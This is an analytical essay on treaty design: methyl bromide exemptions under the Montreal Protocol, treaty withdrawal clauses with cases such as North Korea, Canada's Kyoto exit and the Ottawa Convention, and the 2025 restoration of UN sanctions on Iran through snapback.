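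Quarantine treatment aims to keep out pests that could do serious damage in a new country. Pre-shipment treatment is done shortly before export to meet official pest rules. FreshFruitPortal's *The future of methyl bromide* explains that the importing country makes the treatment a condition of entry.

In California the quarantine exemption also covers farming. The Los Angeles Times' *A pesticide that has been banned for decades is still showing up* (2026) reports on a study that found the state used more than 12 million pounds of methyl bromide, or about 5,400 tonnes, between 2016 and 2023. The American critical-use exemption was 235 tonnes in 2016 and zero after that. In the four counties with the highest use, growers mostly fumigated soil for specialty crops or used the gas in greenhouse nurseries, which seems very similar to the work that used to need a yearly nomination. A nursery's treatment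 can count as quarantine if official rules require its plants to be free of certain pests.

Los Angeles County came fifth, mainly because of cargo at its ports. From January 2023 to April 2024, the average concentration near a Long Beach elementary school downwind of two fumigation sites was twice the state's threshold for long-term health risks. California's tool for comparing pollution between neighbourhoods leaves methyl bromide out because its use is exempt.

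Tonnage under the uncapped exemption fell by about 3,000 tonnes between 2010 and 2024, while developed countries' critical uses fell by about 3,900. If governments had moved farm uses into the uncapped exemption on a large scale, its tonnage should have risen. A smaller shift could still be hidden in the totals, especially before 2010, when the only figure is a rough average.

### Does the design explain the difference?

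The cap and yearly review may explain why critical uses ended while quarantine use, which had neither, continued. A strawberry grower's critical-use exemption had to be renewed, while an exporter's quarantine exemption continued unless somebody stopped it. But the two exemptions also cover different activities, and at least three other differences could have produced the same result.

One possible explanation is the number of users. In 2024, 39 countries reported quarantine and pre-shipment use, whereas only 12 parties, counting the EU as one, have ever had a critical-use exemption. It would be impossible to review every fumigated cargo, but national totals could be reviewed, since 17 countries account for about 94% of quarantine and pre-shipment use and the committee handled more than 140 critical-use nominations for 2005 alone. The number of users might explain why governments didn't want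 a review, but it is a poor reason for the use itself to persist.

Substitutes matter more. By 2004 the parties recognised that feasible alternatives existed for most uses of methyl bromide, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision Ex.I/4*. Where growers lacked one, the yearly review achieved little. Australia's exemption for its strawberry nurseries stayed between 29 and 30 tonnes a year from 2015 to 2023, although the parties had asked to see its research results and Australia had promised to switch if trials succeeded and the alternatives were registered. Canada's exemption didn't change between 2015 and 2020.

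By their 2015 deadline, developing countries had replaced 91.5% of the uses covered by the ban, before any of them could have a critical-use exemption. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel credits mainly investment projects, paid for by the Protocol's fund and by governments. The exemption's yearly review had not started for these countries, so the approaching ban and the money must have caused the replacement.

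The review may still have helped to create substitutes, because a country had to show that it had a research programme to get its exemption. Exporters face no such requirement. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel's *2026 TEAP Progress Report* lists several alternatives for quarantine, including sulfuryl fluoride, phosphine, heat and removing the bark from timber. The parties acknowledged in a decision published by the Ozone Secretariat that some countries may not know about them.

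Legal requirements are the most serious rival explanation. No law forced strawberry farmers to fumigate, but an exporter who stops fumigating may lose the market until the importing country accepts an alternative, however good it is. A cap on exporting countries alone would leave their exporters facing conflicting rules. But governments can change these requirements, since the countries that demand fumigation are themselves parties to the Protocol. Because the exemption is uncapped, they don't have to justify the demand at a yearly meeting.

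Without a cap, countries have wide latitude over how much methyl bromide they use for quarantine and pre-shipment. Reported use fell from 1,259 tonnes in 2010 to 427 in 2024 in China, and from 574 to 113 in South Korea. New Zealand tightened its fumigation rules in 2021, and its use dropped from 857 tonnes that year to 6 in 2022 and 27 in 2024. Its importers may have stocked up first, but stocks alone probably don't explain three years of very low figures. From 2010 to 2024, use rose from 379 tonnes to 1,707 in India and from 24 to 600 in Pakistan. Without those two countries, the world total would have fallen by 46% over that period instead of 27%, although the erratic American figures account for part of the fall.

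The design therefore explains some of the difference between the two tonnages, but probably much less than it appears to. Substitutes and importers' rules account for a large part of it. Several countries made deep cuts under the uncapped exemption, but the exemption has no way of making the others try to do the same.

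## Withdrawal clauses: leaving instead of complying

A country that finds both methyl bromide exemptions too narrow can still leave the Montreal Protocol by giving a year's notice, though none has done so. A state that left would lose its vote and would also lose suppliers and customers, because members restrict trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with non-members. Most treaties also allow withdrawal, but the consequences are usually milder.

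### The terms of leaving

Treaties give states a right to leave much more often than a right to pause their obligations. *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses* (Koremenos, 2016) found withdrawal provisions in 70% of a random sample of 234 agreements and escape clauses in 19%. Only 13 of the agreements had no withdrawal provision, escape clause, or end date.

Some treaties let a state give notice of withdrawal at any time, while others rule out withdrawal for the first few years or allow it only at intervals. Most International Labour Organization conventions, for example, open a one-year window for withdrawal every ten years. Helfer (2005), in *Exiting Treaties*, takes this variety as evidence that governments tailor exit rules to particular treaties, although most lawyers had assumed the clauses were boilerplate.

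The notice period gives the other parties time to respond, and they sometimes offer the departing state a reason to stay. In 2018, President Trump announced that the United States would leave the Universal Postal Union, which sets the rules for international mail. He won lower costs for the United States and cancelled the withdrawal before the notice period ended (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026, *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*). Some scholars, including Koremenos and Nau (2010) in *Exit, No Exit*, expect long notice periods to discourage states from free-riding on their partners.

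Arms treaties usually add a test for leaving. The 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere let a party leave if it decided that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject had jeopardised the "supreme interests" of its country. Negotiators reused the formula in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 and in later American–Soviet agreements. The departing state judges its own reasons, so stating them cannot stop its exit, but it does give the other parties something specific to dispute.

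### What the Vienna Convention adds

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) sets rules for cases that a treaty's drafters left open. Under Article 54, a state can leave on the treaty's own terms, or at any time if all the other parties consent. Helfer (2012) explains in *Terminating Treaties* that any other attempt has no legal effect. A state that stops complying after a defective withdrawal is still a member and may be in breach.

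Article 56 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties covers treaties that have no exit clause. A state may leave such a treaty only if the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave, and it must give at least twelve months' notice. The lawyers who drafted the Convention disagreed about which treaties imply that right. One of them, Humphrey Waldock, proposed including alliances and trade treaties but excluding peace, disarmament and boundary treaties, but the final text doesn't specify any types.

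In 1997, North Korea tried to leave the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which has no withdrawal clause. The UN Human Rights Committee replied that the rights in the Covenant belong to the people living in a country, so a government cannot remove them by withdrawing. The UN Secretary-General also rejected the withdrawal, but on the ground that Article 54 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties required the consent of every other party. North Korea later resumed its participation.

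Article 60 covers material breaches, which are violations of something essential to the treaty's purpose. If a treaty has two parties, a material breach by one entitles the other to suspend or end it. In a larger treaty, the other parties can end it or exclude the violator only if they all agree. A party especially affected by the breach may suspend the treaty between itself and the violator. Any party may suspend its own performance if the breach radically changes everyone's position, as cheating on a disarmament treaty might.

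Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets a state leave or suspend a treaty because of a fundamental change of circumstances. The parties must not have foreseen the change, the old circumstances must have been an essential basis of their consent, and the change must radically transform the obligations they still have to perform. A state cannot rely on a change that its own breach caused. In 1997 the International Court of Justice rejected Hungary's use of this argument to abandon a dam project on the Danube, although communism had fallen and the project's economic prospects had worsened since Hungary signed.

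Leaving does not excuse violations that a state committed while it was a member. A government that expects to miss an obligation therefore has good reason to withdraw before the breach occurs. The table gives the dates of several exits in which timing mattered.

| State and treaty | Notice required | Notice given | Exit took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea, NPT | 3 months | 12 March 1993 | Halted on 11 June 1993, with a day to run |
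| North Korea, NPT | 3 months | 10 January 2003 | 11 January 2003 by its own count, 10 April 2003 with full notice |
| Canada, Kyoto Protocol | 1 year | 15 December 2011 | 15 December 2012 |
| United States, INF Treaty | 6 months | 2 February 2019 | 2 August 2019 |
| Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, Ottawa Convention | 6 months | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland, Ottawa Convention | 6 months | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
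| Poland, Ottawa Convention | 6 months | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

### North Korea and the last day of notice

The NPT obliges states without nuclear weapons not to acquire them and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency check their nuclear material. In 1992 the Agency's samples suggested that North Korea had separated plutonium, a bomb material, more than once, although it had declared doing so only once. The Agency asked to inspect two undeclared sites, and in February 1993 its board gave North Korea about a month to cooperate. North Korea was by then plainly obliged to admit the inspectors, but it announced its withdrawal from the treaty instead.

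In its statement of reasons, North Korea cited a joint American–South Korean military exercise and the Agency's alleged bias. The United States, Britain and Russia, the treaty's depositaries, questioned whether these were extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject. They could not block the withdrawal on that ground, so the dispute went to the Security Council, which asked North Korea to reconsider, and then to talks with the United States. The notice period gave both sides a deadline for a bargain. The day before it ended, North Korea said it was suspending the withdrawal for as long as it considered necessary. The following year it agreed to freeze its plutonium programme in exchange for fuel oil and two nuclear power reactors.

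That bargain collapsed in late 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December and announced in January that its withdrawal would take effect the next day, arguing that it had already served all but one day of its notice in 1993. The argument was weak because the Vienna Convention allows a state to revoke a notice before it takes effect but does not provide for pausing one for nearly ten years, and because the other parties would have had no chance to respond to the new events.

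The dispute over the notice soon mattered little, because the three-month period would have ended in April 2003 anyway. The Agency's board referred the case to the Security Council in February, but the Council took no formal action. Chairs of the treaty's later conferences avoided deciding whether North Korea was still a member. North Korea faced much lighter consequences for leaving the treaty than for its nuclear test, after which the Council first imposed sanctions in October 2006.

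In 2009 the Security Council affirmed that a state that leaves the NPT remains responsible for violations it committed as a member. This restates general law. It does not solve the timing problem, because the Council still has to agree on a response. Iranian politicians threatened to withdraw from the treaty in 2025, when UN sanctions on Iran returned.

### Canada leaves before the count

Under the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, Canada promised to keep its average greenhouse gas emissions in 2008–2012 at 6% below their 1990 level. By 2009 they were about 17% above it. Officials could judge compliance only after the period ended and countries had been given extra time to buy emission credits from others. In December 2011 Peter Kent, the environment minister, announced that Canada would leave the protocol. He put the cost of meeting the target at about C$14 billion.

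The exit took effect sixteen days before the end of the five-year period, so Canada was no longer a party when the final count fell due. A notice sent in January 2012 would have come too late. Lawyers can argue that Canada had broken its promise in substance, because four years of high emissions had made the target practically unreachable. But the obligation concerned a five-year total, and nobody could formally find that Canada had exceeded it. Under a yearly limit, the breaches from before the withdrawal would have stayed on record.

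China and the head of the UN's climate secretariat criticised Canada's decision to withdraw. Daniel Turp, a law professor, challenged it in Canada's Federal Court and lost in July 2012. The government had meanwhile persuaded Parliament to repeal the law that required it to plan for the target. No other party withdrew or imposed a penalty on Canada.

Leaving may not have saved Canada C$14 billion, because the penalty for staying and missing the target was also weak. A country that emitted too much would have its allowance for the next period cut by 1.3 tonnes for every excess tonne and lose the right to sell credits. Japan and Russia refused targets for the next period but remained in the Protocol, and Canada could have done the same. By leaving, Canada may mainly have escaped an official finding that it had missed its target, or the political pressure to buy credits to avoid one.

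### The INF Treaty and an alleged breach

In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. The obligation was permanent and did not depend on a trigger. The right to respond to a breach became relevant in 2018. The United States had been accusing Russia since 2014 of testing a cruise missile with a banned range. Russia denied it and claimed that American missile-defence launchers in Europe could fire prohibited missiles.

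No independent body could decide who was right. Inspections under the INF Treaty had ended in 2001, and only the two parties sat on its commission. On 4 December 2018, Mike Pompeo, the American secretary of state, declared Russia in material breach and gave it sixty days to comply. NATO's foreign ministers supported him, and the Dutch government had already said that its own intelligence confirmed the violation. This support made the accusation more credible, though all of it came from American allies.

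In January, Russia showed journalists the missile's container and said the missile's range was 480 km, just under the limit. The United States then suspended its obligations immediately in response to the breach, and also gave six months' notice of withdrawal under the supreme interests clause. Russia suspended its own obligations the same day. The treaty formally remained in force, but the notice period could no longer protect either side because both had suspended their obligations.

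Sixteen days after the treaty ended, the United States tested a ground-launched missile that flew more than 500 km. Russia had proposed that neither side deploy such missiles in Europe, but NATO did not find the offer credible because it thought Russia's were already there. In 2024 the United States sent a launcher for such missiles to the Philippines, and Russia fired a new intermediate-range missile at Ukraine. In August 2025 Russia announced that it no longer considered itself bound by its own moratorium on deploying these missiles.

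The United States left the INF Treaty in response to what was probably a real Russian breach, and a state cannot be expected to keep a two-party bargain alone. But leaving also released Russia from the treaty's missile ban. The United States might have been more reluctant to accept that if China, which had never joined the treaty and was building many missiles in the banned range, had not given it another reason to leave.

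### Landmines and the rule against leaving in wartime

The Ottawa Convention of 1997 bans anti-personnel mines in all circumstances. A state may leave with six months' notice and a full explanation of its reasons, but if it is in an armed conflict when the six months end, the withdrawal does not take effect until the conflict is over. The drafters wanted to prevent governments from abandoning the ban when they were most tempted to use mines. The Geneva Conventions delay withdrawal during conflict in a similar way.

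In March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland recommended leaving the Ottawa Convention because the military threat from Russia and Belarus had grown. Finland announced the same intention in April. None of the five states had a new treaty obligation, and Russia, which never joined the Convention, was already laying mines in Ukraine. The five were preparing for a possible future war. The UN Secretary-General and humanitarian organisations urged them to stay, but no government imposed sanctions, and all five withdrawals took effect on schedule. Norway, which also borders Russia, remained a party.

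The wartime rule probably encouraged them to leave early. A state that fears invasion has to give notice while its neighbours are still only threatening, because it can leave only if it is still at peace when the six months' notice ends. The rule therefore keeps the ban in force during a war only for states that have not already left.

Ukraine had waited too long to use this route. President Volodymyr Zelensky signed a decree on withdrawal in June 2025, but under the Convention the withdrawal could not take effect while the war with Russia continued. In July Ukraine told the United Nations that it was suspending the Convention's operation. Several other parties objected, and they had the stronger legal argument. The Convention does not provide for suspension, and not all parties had consented to it. Ukraine could not rely on Article 60 of the Vienna Convention, because Russia could not breach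 a treaty it had not joined. Ukraine could argue under Article 62 that the full-scale invasion was a fundamental change of circumstances, but that article covers only unforeseen changes, and the Convention's rule for members at war shows that its drafters had foreseen war.

Ukraine's military case was much stronger than its legal one, since it was defending itself against a much larger army that freely used the banned weapon. Its partners had little desire to punish it, and the United States, also outside the Convention, had already supplied it with anti-personnel mines. The limit on withdrawal did not make Ukraine comply. Ukraine would otherwise have withdrawn lawfully, but instead it suspended the Convention, which most treaty lawyers would call a breach.

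### How often states leave

Helfer counted 1,547 withdrawals from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004, compared with 32,021 ratifications. From 1975 onwards there was about one withdrawal every ten days. Only 191 of the 5,416 treaties concluded after 1945, or 3.5%, had lost a member this way, so withdrawals were concentrated in a small number of agreements. Among treaties from 1945–49, the share was 14%. Older treaties had more time to lose members, but Helfer also suggests that governments leave some treaties because they have become outdated.

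The total includes states that left an old convention because they had ratified its replacement, so it is a poor measure of broken promises. In *Damaged Relations*, Schmidt (2023) counted only exits in which one state left while the others remained bound, and found 572 between 1945 and 2010, against 74,255 ratifications, or fewer than one per hundred. The two databases evidently also count ratifications differently, so the rates are not directly comparable.

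Helfer's figures also leave out some of the most revealing cases, including threats to withdraw, notices that a state took back before they took effect, and departures from treaties with no exit clause. Neither North Korea's 1993 notice nor its 1997 attempt to leave the Covenant would appear.

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found 387 withdrawals from international organisations between 1914 and 2022, fewer than four a year across all countries. The rate has not risen recently. About 90% of threats to leave did not lead to withdrawal, and about half the states that left came back. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas regard withdrawal mainly as a bargaining tool, which fits North Korea in 1993 much better than Canada in 2011. States were more likely to leave if their preferences had diverged from other members' or their power was declining. They were no more likely to leave organisations with strong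 enforcement.

The last finding goes against the idea that governments routinely leave treaties with strict obligations. But Downs and colleagues' orchestra problem applies here too, since states that dislike enforcement may never have joined. The databases rarely record why a state left, and they cannot show how many withdrawals followed a trigger or how many governments complied because leaving would have been awkward.

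### The American withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

On his first day back in office in January 2025, Trump ordered the United States to leave the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization (WHO). Both exits took effect a year later. In February he ordered a review of every intergovernmental organisation the country belonged to (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas 2025, *Exit from International Organizations*). In July the United States gave notice that it would leave UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, at the end of 2026, which will be its third exit from the agency.

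A notice period can give voters a chance to reverse a withdrawal only if an election falls within it, as one did in Trump's first term. In 2020 he gave the WHO a year's notice, and President Joe Biden cancelled it on taking office in January 2021, before it took effect. The Paris agreement barred withdrawal notices for its first three years, so the US exit took effect the day after the 2020 election, and the United States rejoined within four months. The one-year notice periods that began in January 2025 ended with Trump still in office.

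The WHO also shows how a condition on exit can fail. The WHO's constitution has no withdrawal clause. When the Soviet Union and its allies walked out around 1949, the organisation treated them as inactive members, and they paid part of their missed dues when they returned. When the United States joined in 1948, Congress reserved the right to leave, provided that the country gave a year's notice and paid that year's dues in full. The United States left in January 2026 with about $260 million unpaid, and its government denied that it had to pay before leaving.

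A presidential memorandum of 7 January 2026 listed 66 more bodies for withdrawal, including the 1992 climate convention on which the Kyoto and Paris agreements rest. The break with international organisations was smaller than that number suggests. According to Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, the list included only a handful of the roughly 90 formal intergovernmental organisations to which the United States belongs. Most of the non-UN entries were forums, funds or coalitions. The list also included the UN University, which no country can leave because it has no member states. The United States kept its seats in the UN, where it has a veto in the Security Council, and in the World Bank, where it has the most votes.

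Hardly any of these exits followed a trigger as North Korea's did. The administration mostly wanted to end ongoing commitments and payments that it thought no longer served American interests. The exits still matter for triggered obligations, because a partner deciding how much to rely on a future American promise will consider how easily earlier ones ended.

### Does easy exit deepen commitments or empty them?

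Helfer describes easy exit as a form of insurance, since a government that can leave if a treaty turns out badly is more willing to join and may accept deeper obligations. An exit clause may also encourage a state that can no longer comply to say so publicly instead of cheating in secret.

Partners can anticipate withdrawal, just as they can anticipate the use of an escape clause. In a model by Richardson and Staehler, a change in domestic politics can make a government want to renege, and the depth of cooperation affects how likely it is to leave. Because exit is possible, governments choose a shallower agreement from the start. *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law* argues that states bargain over exit costs, which helps explain why weak agreements often become more constraining. Allowing an easy exit may therefore be necessary to bring in a reluctant state, with stricter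 rules to follow.

Both arguments could be right, but about different treaties. A withdrawal clause that acts as insurance should deepen a commitment when a bad outcome is uncertain and a state would lose something by leaving. The right to leave makes a commitment empty when a state can benefit for years and then withdraw just before it has to meet its own obligations. Canada's case is close to the second, although Canada had gained little from other countries' cuts that it would not have gained outside the treaty.

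Schmidt offers the best evidence that leaving a treaty harms the departing state. He compared how often treaty members and non-members ratified agreements with that state before and after its exit. He used only the first exit from each treaty so that later ones would not confuse the results. In the seven years after an exit, the remaining members ratified 7.9% fewer treaties with the departing state than they otherwise would have, while non-members' ratifications did not change.

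A new government hostile to cooperation might cause both the exit and the later decline, but then the decline should have extended to non-members. That makes Schmidt's explanation that broken commitments damage particular relationships more convincing, though not conclusive, because a government may turn against one group of partners and not others. The effect was modest, and it spread to other subjects only after exits from security or economic treaties. A government leaving an environmental treaty can therefore expect less trouble on other subjects, which is consistent with how little Canada suffered.

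Forbidding exit does not reliably keep countries bound, as the Soviet departure from the WHO and Ukraine's suspension show. A longer notice period may work better. Suppose the countries that share a fishery learn the size of the stock each January and must halve their catch from July if it is too low. With six months' notice, a country can see the result in January and leave before the cut begins. With eighteen months' notice, it has to fish at the reduced level for a year before it can leave. The longer period acts like the fee in Rosendorff and Milner's model, and it does not burden a country that intends to stay. It gives less protection against a government that anticipates the trigger and gives notice before it fires, as Russia's neighbours did with the landmine ban.

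## Iran, 2025: sanctions that return unless a vote stops them

A state can defeat a trigger by leaving the agreement before it fires, or by voting to stop the deciding body from acting. The drafters of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran worried mostly about the vote, so they wrote a rule that would restore UN sanctions on Iran if the Security Council did nothing. The process under that rule finished in September 2025, but more than a year later two of the Council's permanent members still maintained that the sanctions had never returned.

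### The veto problem

Under the deal, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, Iran limited its uranium enrichment, which yields reactor fuel or, taken further, bomb material. It also gave the International Atomic Energy Agency more power to check its compliance. In return, the UN, the United States and the EU lifted sanctions.

A Security Council resolution needs nine votes out of fifteen, and any of the five permanent members (the United States, Britain, France, Russia and China) can veto it. If Iran broke the deal, Western governments would want the UN sanctions back, but Russia or China could veto a new resolution to restore them. Keeping the sanctions in force as a precaution would have removed Iran's main reason to sign.

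The drafters responded by changing what the Council votes on. After a complaint, the Council votes on whether to continue the relief, and if that resolution fails, the old sanctions return, which diplomats call snapback. A single permanent member can therefore restore the sanctions by vetoing the resolution, even if the other fourteen members want to keep the relief. The rule goes further than the EU's reverse majority voting, which applies only after ministers have found a state at fault by an ordinary vote. Russia and China accepted the rule when the Council unanimously adopted the text, according to the United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015).

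### From complaint to sanctions

RUSI's *Explaining UN 'Snapback' in the Iran Deal* and Wolters Kluwer's *The Dispute Resolution Mechanism that Could Lead to the Snap Back* describe the deal's own dispute procedure. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231 (2015)* sets out the later steps.

| Step | Time allowed | What can end the process |
|---|---|---|
| A joint commission of the deal's participants discusses the complaint | 15 days, or longer if all agree | A settlement |
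| Foreign ministers discuss it, and a three-member board may give a non-binding opinion | 15 days, or longer if all agree | A settlement |
| The joint commission considers it again | 5 days | A settlement |
| The complaining state notifies the Security Council | No deadline | The state decides not to notify |
| The Council votes on continuing the relief | Within 30 days of the notification | Nine votes in favour and no veto |
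| The sanctions return | Midnight GMT after the thirtieth day | The notifying state reports a settlement, or the Council decides otherwise |

If no member has proposed a resolution within ten days of the notification, the Council's president must do so, but the sanctions return even if the president fails to and no vote is held. A participating state can start the process if it "believes" an issue amounts to significant non-performance, without having to prove a violation.

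Under the resolution, the restored sanctions do not apply retroactively to contracts companies have already signed with Iran. But this protection is thin, because work under those contracts must be consistent with both the deal and the earlier sanctions resolutions.

Snapback could penalize only Iran. Iran Watch's *The JCPOA Dispute Mechanism* notes that the drafters designed the dispute procedure for Iranian violations, not Iranian complaints. If another participant broke the deal, Iran could stop meeting its own commitments but could not penalize that participant through the Security Council. Resolution 2231 also records Iran's warning that it would treat a return of the sanctions as grounds to stop meeting its commitments.

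Resolution 2231 was due to expire on 18 October 2025, ten years after the deal's formal adoption, and the Council would then drop the Iranian nuclear issue from its agenda. Under paragraph 9, the resolution would not expire if the old sanctions had already returned.

### The American attempt of 2020

In May 2018 President Trump ended US participation in the deal and restored US sanctions. Iran began to exceed the deal's nuclear limits in July 2019. On 14 January 2020 France, Germany and Britain opened the dispute procedure, but on 4 February they and the other participants extended the talks indefinitely, according to a chart by Iran Watch.

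The United States then tried to use snapback itself. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran’s Program and U.N. Sanctions Reimposition* (2025) reports that in August 2020 the Council rejected an American proposal to extend restrictions on arms sales to and from Iran due to expire that October. On 20 August Mike Pompeo, the secretary of state, notified the Council that Iran was in significant non-performance.

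In a paper that the United Nations circulated in 2020, the United States argued that Resolution 2231 names it as a participant and gives every participating state the right to notify. It said its 2018 announcement had ended its involvement in a non-binding political deal but could not change a Council resolution. It also argued that the deal had no withdrawal clause.

The other five powers in the deal rejected the claim, and Guterres, the UN secretary-general, wrote that a majority of Council members did not regard Pompeo's letter as the notification that snapback requires. The five powers held that a participant is a state that takes part, and the United States had stopped attending the joint commission. In their view, the list in Resolution 2231 might only identify the states involved in July 2015. Their position drew on the legal principle that a party that disowns its obligations cannot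 claim the rights that came with them. Critics also objected to the purpose of the American move, which a legal memo published by Just Security (2020) described as part of an effort to eliminate the deal altogether.

The American reading of the resolution was defensible, and the text does not specify what happens when a participant stops meeting its commitments. But that reading would have let a state that had abandoned its half of the bargain cancel the other half too. It is hard to believe that Russia, China or Iran would have agreed to that in 2015.

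The thirty days passed without a vote. Under the resolution, that should have restored the sanctions if Pompeo's letter was valid, and on 19 September he declared them restored. Guterres wrote the same day that he could take no action because of the uncertainty. The Council could have asked the International Court of Justice for an opinion but did not, and no other body could settle the question. In February 2021 the Biden administration withdrew the American claim that the sanctions had returned.

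The sanctions could return without a vote, but the process still depended on other states accepting that someone had validly started it.

### August to October 2025

By 2025 Iran had enriched about 440 kg of uranium to 60%. The deal's limit was 3.67%, and a bomb needs roughly 90%. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June. Snapback was due to expire in October and took thirty days from notification, so France, Germany and Britain had until about mid-September to notify the Security Council.

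On 28 August 2025, France, Germany and the United Kingdom notified the UN Security Council that they believed Iran was in significant breach of the 2015 nuclear deal. They also offered to extend Resolution 2231 if Iran resumed cooperation with inspectors, addressed concerns about its uranium stockpile and returned to serious negotiations. On 9 September, in Cairo, Iran and the International Atomic Energy Agency agreed on terms for inspecting all of Iran's nuclear facilities, including the bombed ones.

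On 19 September the Security Council voted on whether to continue sanctions relief. Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted for it, nine members voted against, and Guyana and South Korea abstained (United Nations, *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*). Russia and China then proposed extending the deal by six months, to 18 April 2026, but this failed on 26 September by the same count (United Nations, *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*). France said Iran had refused concrete steps, such as revealing where its highly enriched uranium was. Slovenia and Sierra Leone objected that the extension set no precise conditions for Iran. The sanctions returned on 27 September.

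Vetoes did not decide either vote, because four votes in favour were too few to pass a resolution. The reversed default still mattered a great deal. If all nine members who voted against relief had supported an ordinary sanctions resolution, it would have had just enough votes to pass, but Russia and China would certainly have vetoed it.

### The argument that nothing returned

The Russian representative told the Council on 26 September, "There has been no snapback and there will be no snapback." Russia, China and Iran say that Resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025 and that the sanctions ended with it. Paragraph 9 of the resolution prevents this if the sanctions had already returned, so their argument holds only if the European notification was void.

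They give two reasons for thinking it was. One is that the Europeans had skipped the deal's dispute procedure, which a paper circulated by the United Nations (2025) treats as the necessary starting point. This reason is weak, because the Europeans had opened that procedure in 2020 and Resolution 2231 only "encourages" participants to use it. The other is that the three European countries had lost the right to snapback through "chronic violations" of their own, as Russia told the Council in March 2026 (United Nations, *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over 'Snapback' Sanctions*). This resembles the European objection to Pompeo. France replied that it had never violated the deal.

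The complaint had some merit, since Britain and the EU had kept some sanctions they were due to lift in October 2023, citing Iran's violations. But the European claim was much stronger than the American one. The Europeans had never left the deal, and most of the Council accepted their notification and voted on it, which the Council had refused to do for the United States.

### Who carried out the sanctions

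The restored resolutions ban arms deals with Iran, freeze assets abroad and penalise work on its ballistic missiles. Britain and the EU reimposed their own earlier sanctions within days, and Japan and Türkiye froze the assets of listed Iranian organisations. Guterres, who took no action in 2020, proposed experts to monitor the sanctions. In November 2026 Iran complained that the International Atomic Energy Agency's latest report treated the old resolutions as binding again, according to the Iranian news agency Young Journalists Club.

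Russia and China did not recognise the sanctions and had several chances to obstruct them. The resolutions had originally created a committee of all fifteen Council members to oversee the sanctions and a panel of experts to investigate violations. Both were formally restored, but the committee's members must choose a chair by consensus and could not agree on one. The dispute spread to the Council's other committees, which also needed new chairs for 2026. Massoud (2026), in *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock*, reported in August that the Council had still not agreed on any of the chairs. Pakistan had suggested separating the Iran committee from the rest.

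The panel never started work. According to The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026), Russia and China rejected the eight experts the UN proposed in April. The panel's mandate was due to lapse on 26 September 2026, and the United States proposed extending it by a year.

| Date | Draft resolution | For | Against | Abstained | What its failure meant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
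| 19 September 2025 | Continue the sanctions relief | 4 | 9 | 2 | The sanctions returned |
| 26 September 2025 | Extend the deal's term by six months | 4 | 9 | 2 | The sanctions returned the next day |
| 17 September 2026 | Extend the expert panel by a year | 11 | 2 | 2 | The panel lapsed |

Eleven Council members voted to extend the monitoring panel, but Russia and China vetoed the extension. Under Resolution 2231, the sanctions returned unless the Council voted to stop them, while the bodies that oversee them still depended on the Council's agreement. The resolution could have let the panel last as long as the sanctions and had the Council's president chair the committee until members agreed on somebody else. Russia and China might not have accepted that in 2015, though they had made a larger concession by giving up their power to veto the sanctions' return.

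The missing panel also makes compliance hard to judge. Britain accuses Russia of helping Iran to evade sanctions, and the American representative said the experts would have "shined the light" on prohibited defence cooperation between Iran and its partners. Those accusations may well be right, but they come from governments in conflict with the accused. NDTV's *Russia, China Veto US Proposal At UN On Iran Sanctions Monitoring* (2026) mentions a possible substitute, a monitoring team of like-minded states modelled on the one that replaced the UN's North Korea panel. By 1 October the United States was pressing for a new multilateral body, according to Massoud's *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026). Such a team can publish evidence, but Russia and China will dispute it more easily than a UN panel's findings.

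Even a working panel could only have reported violations. UN members are legally bound to carry out the Council's decisions, but the Council cannot punish a permanent member that refuses, because that would take another resolution, which the member could veto. Reversing the default meant that no permanent member could veto the return of sanctions, but each government still had to enforce them at its own ports and banks. The two permanent members most likely to trade arms with Iran saw no obligation to enforce them.

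### The position after the war of 2026

A new war with Iran began on 28 February 2026, and it again hit nuclear facilities. The Security Council could still meet on the subject, because a vote on the agenda is procedural and nobody can veto it, but the Council could do little at those meetings. Russia and China lost votes on the agenda by 11 to 2 in March and again in October.

In September, for the first time in 20 years, the International Atomic Energy Agency's board referred Iran to the Council for failing to comply with its reporting obligations. According to NDTV's *UN Nuclear Watchdog Chief Urges Iran To Grant Access*, observers saw the referral as largely symbolic because Russia and China can veto any new sanctions. Snapback can be used only once and has already restored the old sanctions, so anything stronger needs an ordinary Council vote.

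Lifting the sanctions has become difficult too. The Council would need to pass a resolution, which the United States, Britain or France could veto. American and British diplomats said in 2025 that negotiations could still end the sanctions, but Iran has little reason to trust that after an American president withdrew from the last agreement. *Iran rejects UN Sec. Gen.’s report on expired resolution 2231* (Tehran Times, 2026) describes a letter of 2 December 2026 in which Iran's UN mission still insisted that Resolution 2231 and everything under it had ended in October 2025.

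### Did the trigger damage the inspections?

Snapback was supposed to protect a deal whose main benefit was inspectors' access to Iran's nuclear program. Critics can argue that using it destroyed what remained of that access. The Congressional Research Service explained that if Iran ended its participation in the deal altogether, inspectors would keep their powers under Iran's basic agreement with the agency, but they would lose access to some sites that support enrichment without holding nuclear material and would have fewer ways to find undeclared work.

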